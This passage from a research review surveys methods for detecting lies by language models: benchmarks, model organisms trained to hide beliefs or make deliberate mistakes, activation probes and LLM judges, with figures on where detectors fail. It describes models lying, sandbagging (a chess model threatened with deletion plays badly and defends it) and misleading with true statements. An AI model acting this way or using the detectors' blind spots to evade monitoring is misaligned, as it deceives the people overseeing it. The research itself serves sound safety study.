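| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to such a question |
| Insider trading | Whether it traded on inside information |
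| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender |
| Soft trigger | Yes-or-no questions, when a trigger phrase appears |

The last two datasets use model organisms, which are models trained to lie. The benchmark's detectors include a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions and a language model that judges the transcript. Another probe reads the activation at the word "No", which the researchers insert as the model's answer to "Was your last response deceptive?" The language-model judge did best overall. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, the instruction-trained probes were near chance on most of the datasets in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed.

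The knowledge report was the hardest dataset, and only a probe trained on the benchmark's own labels detected the lies in that dataset. The instruction-trained probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

The wording of the replies could produce a score like this. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A detector that flagged every denial of knowledge as a lie would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (125/139 − 135/2,000)/2, or 0.916, and one that treated every denial as honest would score 0.084. A probe that gives confident assertions higher deception scores could therefore end up near 0.12 without detecting anything about what the model knows.

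Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal on Mistral in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. After training on invented, exaggerated and incomplete statements from another dataset, their five ordinary types of probe had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 on the knowledge report at both depths they tested. They infer that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge. On Llama, however, Al Zami and colleagues used the same training recipe at two layers and got an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, so the reversal on that model depends on the layer. Even so, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

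### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many of the organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which also gives unreliable answers about its own behaviour. When asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, the ordinary Llama model claimed to have them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

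The researchers therefore built 13 organisms of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. The seven kinds of organism include one that makes deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English, one that invents academic citations about AI safety, and two that hold a fixed belief about the user's gender. To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and the denial, and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions. They had GPT-5.5 tidy the responses, and discarded any whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then trained the model on the rest without the system prompt.

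An organism trained to believe that the user is female translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer and should deny it, and then did so. On new questions where gender was relevant, the Qwen 3.5 organisms used the trained belief 60% of the time on average and the Qwen 3.6 organisms 78%, compared with 49% for the best earlier organism, from Liars' Bench. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These figures are good evidence that the beliefs are more than memorised answers, though the written reasoning might not reflect the computation that produces the answer.

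For comparison, the study also collected lies from ordinary models that a prompt had told or pressured to lie about trivia. It used 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and four detectors:

- the instruction-trained probe from the 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
- a new probe, trained on the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?";
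- the method of *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities of the answers;
- GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, reading the model's reasoning and reply but not its system prompt.

All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the tested model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Part of the judge's improvement comes from having more text to read. It scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that write no separate reasoning.

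The next table compares lies from the trained organisms with prompted lies from their base models. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

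At its threshold, the instruction-trained probe was almost no better than guessing on trained liars, but it still ranked a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, so much of its failure came from a badly placed threshold. The two probes have the same AUROC, so the new one did better because its threshold carried over better. Cooney and colleagues had found an earlier threshold problem when they reproduced the 2025 study. Its released code did not set the threshold as the paper described, and correcting this reduced the share of role-play lies the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

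Fine-tuning can change how well a probe works on a model, but it doesn't explain all of the decline. Cooney and colleagues gave the gender instructions as a system prompt to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The instruction-trained probe still did badly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, and they attribute its later decline to the fine-tuning. But the probe may have partly detected the instruction to deny, which was in the prompted model's context but not the fine-tuned one's.

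The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. The test favoured the judge, which reads the model's reasoning, because the researchers had selected training responses in which the belief was visible in that reasoning. A model that lied without writing about it would not have passed their check. They describe a circularity that affects all such work. Researchers can prove that a model holds a hidden belief only if they can already detect its lie in some setting, so the lies that are hardest to detect are never tested. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still help as one tool among several in an audit.

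### Training on a model's own lies

Many probes learn from sentences that researchers wrote and presented as the model's own. If this were why they fail on new kinds of lie, training on lies that the model produced itself should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, research for Anthropic that collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, the system prompt threatens a chess model with deletion if it plays too well, and the model chooses a bad move and defends it. In another, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then chooses a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. The models wrote these lies themselves, but usually under pressure, and in some debate settings the system prompt told them to lie.

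Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors, not linear probes. The models read a transcript and answered whether it contained a lie. They were trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On the held-out types, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more settings didn't improve transfer. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on the deliberate chess mistakes, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie.

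The labels may explain some of this. A second check by GPT-5 changed about 25% of them. The instructions for that check also defined omissions, exaggerations and misleading truths as lies, which is much broader than asserting something the model believes to be false. The settings may also share no single property that a detector could learn. In the star example, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason rather than concealing the true one.

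FAR.AI's probes, by contrast, kept improving as it added training data. It labelled only statements that any competent model should recognise as false, so consistent labels may matter more than whether the model wrote the lie itself. The comparison is loose, because the two projects used different detectors and tests. Hopkins and colleagues also found that Qwen3-235B, when asked, could identify lies in its own transcripts with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, so a capable model reading the transcripts needed no special training to detect lies in most of these settings.

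### Why probes fail on new kinds of lie

Even with perfect labels, a probe can transfer from one kind of lie to another only if the lies have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare a model that lies to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may choose each move through a fresh search, without any component that represents the attack.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. Their paper is a later version of the comparison of 2,000 deception probes described in the previous section. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, from a set trained on instructions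 for particular types such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797. (The reported relative gain of 20.5% makes the starting point look like 0.53, but it is an average of ten separate percentages, one of them 86%.)

The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. When they instead generated replies of 16 known types, the matching probe beat the general one on 12 types and was among the three best probes on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. Many of the probes also gave similar scores, and the researchers sorted the 16 into four groups. So probes seem able to distinguish several kinds of deception, but fewer than the instructions name.

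Al Zami and colleagues instead separated a model's persona from its knowledge. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, then took the difference between the average activations for the two as a persona direction. On Llama, this direction averaged an AUROC of 0.899 over five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-trained probe at the same layer. On Qwen, it averaged 0.441, which is worse than chance.

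To find a knowledge direction, they compared questions whose answers the model knows with questions nobody could answer, such as private details of real places. They put the same denial of knowledge after every question, so the two sets did not differ in their replies. Then they tested both directions on identically worded knowledge-report replies, such as "I do not know the answer," which is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. The table gives the AUROC, and its last column gives the upper end of the range that contained 95% of random directions.

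| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The text-only monitors of the previous section could not separate these lies from the honest denials from the reply alone. The knowledge direction separates them moderately well on Llama and Mistral. Except on Mistral, persona directions do little better than random ones, which suggests that they mostly respond to how a reply is worded. The result for Gemma is uncertain because it rests on 34 lies whose replies share only an opening sentence. The questions before the replies also differ, so part of the signal may come from the questions' topics. Combining the two directions did not produce a practical detector. When Al Zami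 and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

A third explanation is that the useful signal occupies a small part of activation space and ordinary training gives too much weight to the rest. The search by Yoo and Skapars, described in the previous section, supports this, since 8 to 15 directions were enough for a role-play probe to generalize to new situations. A role-play probe restricted to the directions that best separate honest from deceptive replies in the new situation did worse than chance on sandbagging, so the search did not simply find those directions.

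These explanations are compatible, and the subspace result partly supports the first. If one small set of directions worked for every kind of deception, the search should have found nearly the same set each time. On the full datasets it selected 13, 7 and 14 directions for the three situations, and only five directions appeared in more than one selection. This is weak evidence that the signals differ between situations, because several sets of directions may have worked equally well. Al Zami and colleagues identify one such difference, between acting a part and concealing knowledge. None of the three studies establishes that a probe trained in advance will work on a kind of lie its designers did not think of.

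### Deception without false statements

A speaker can also mislead without lying. In the American court case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether truth probes catch answers that are true but misleading. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading but true one. For a question about Broadcom's industry, the misleading answer is that the company originally made LEDs. Given two examples and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times.

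Berger then trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to all three kinds of answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe flagged, first for probes trained and tested on single statements, then for those trained and tested on statements that answer a question in a dialogue.

| Model | False answers | Misleading but true | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
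| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 83.5 | 53.6 / 74.2 | 22.7 / 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.4 / 64.9 | 56.7 / 82.5 | 27.8 / 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.5 / 80.4 | 47.4 / 63.9 | 17.5 / 5.2 |

Without the dialogue, the probes missed about half of the misleading answers. Including it raised detection by 16 to 26 percentage points and reduced false alarms. But many of the misleading answers don't address the question. For example, one answers a question about what hippos eat with a remark about the prey of African predators. The probes may have learned to flag answers that don't fit the question, in which case they would also flag honest answers that are off topic.

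Berger presents his result as a challenge to Smith and colleagues' claim that a detector of known falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception. They had in mind combining the detector with interrogation of the model. A model asked whether it had tried to mislead someone would have to confess, lie or evade again. Bronston's answer was a reply to a follow-up question, so interrogation helps only if the questioner notices the evasion and insists on a direct answer.

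The experiment provides weaker evidence about probes trained to detect deceptive intent. Berger ran the prepared answers through the models without the instruction to deceive, so the activations reflect a misleading sentence rather than an attempt to mislead. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on instructions to be evasive, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on generated examples of evasion. Many of their other probes also did well on those examples, so the test may have been easy. Berger proposes looking instead for a model's representation of what its listener will come to believe, since a misleading truth and a lie can both be meant to create the same false belief.
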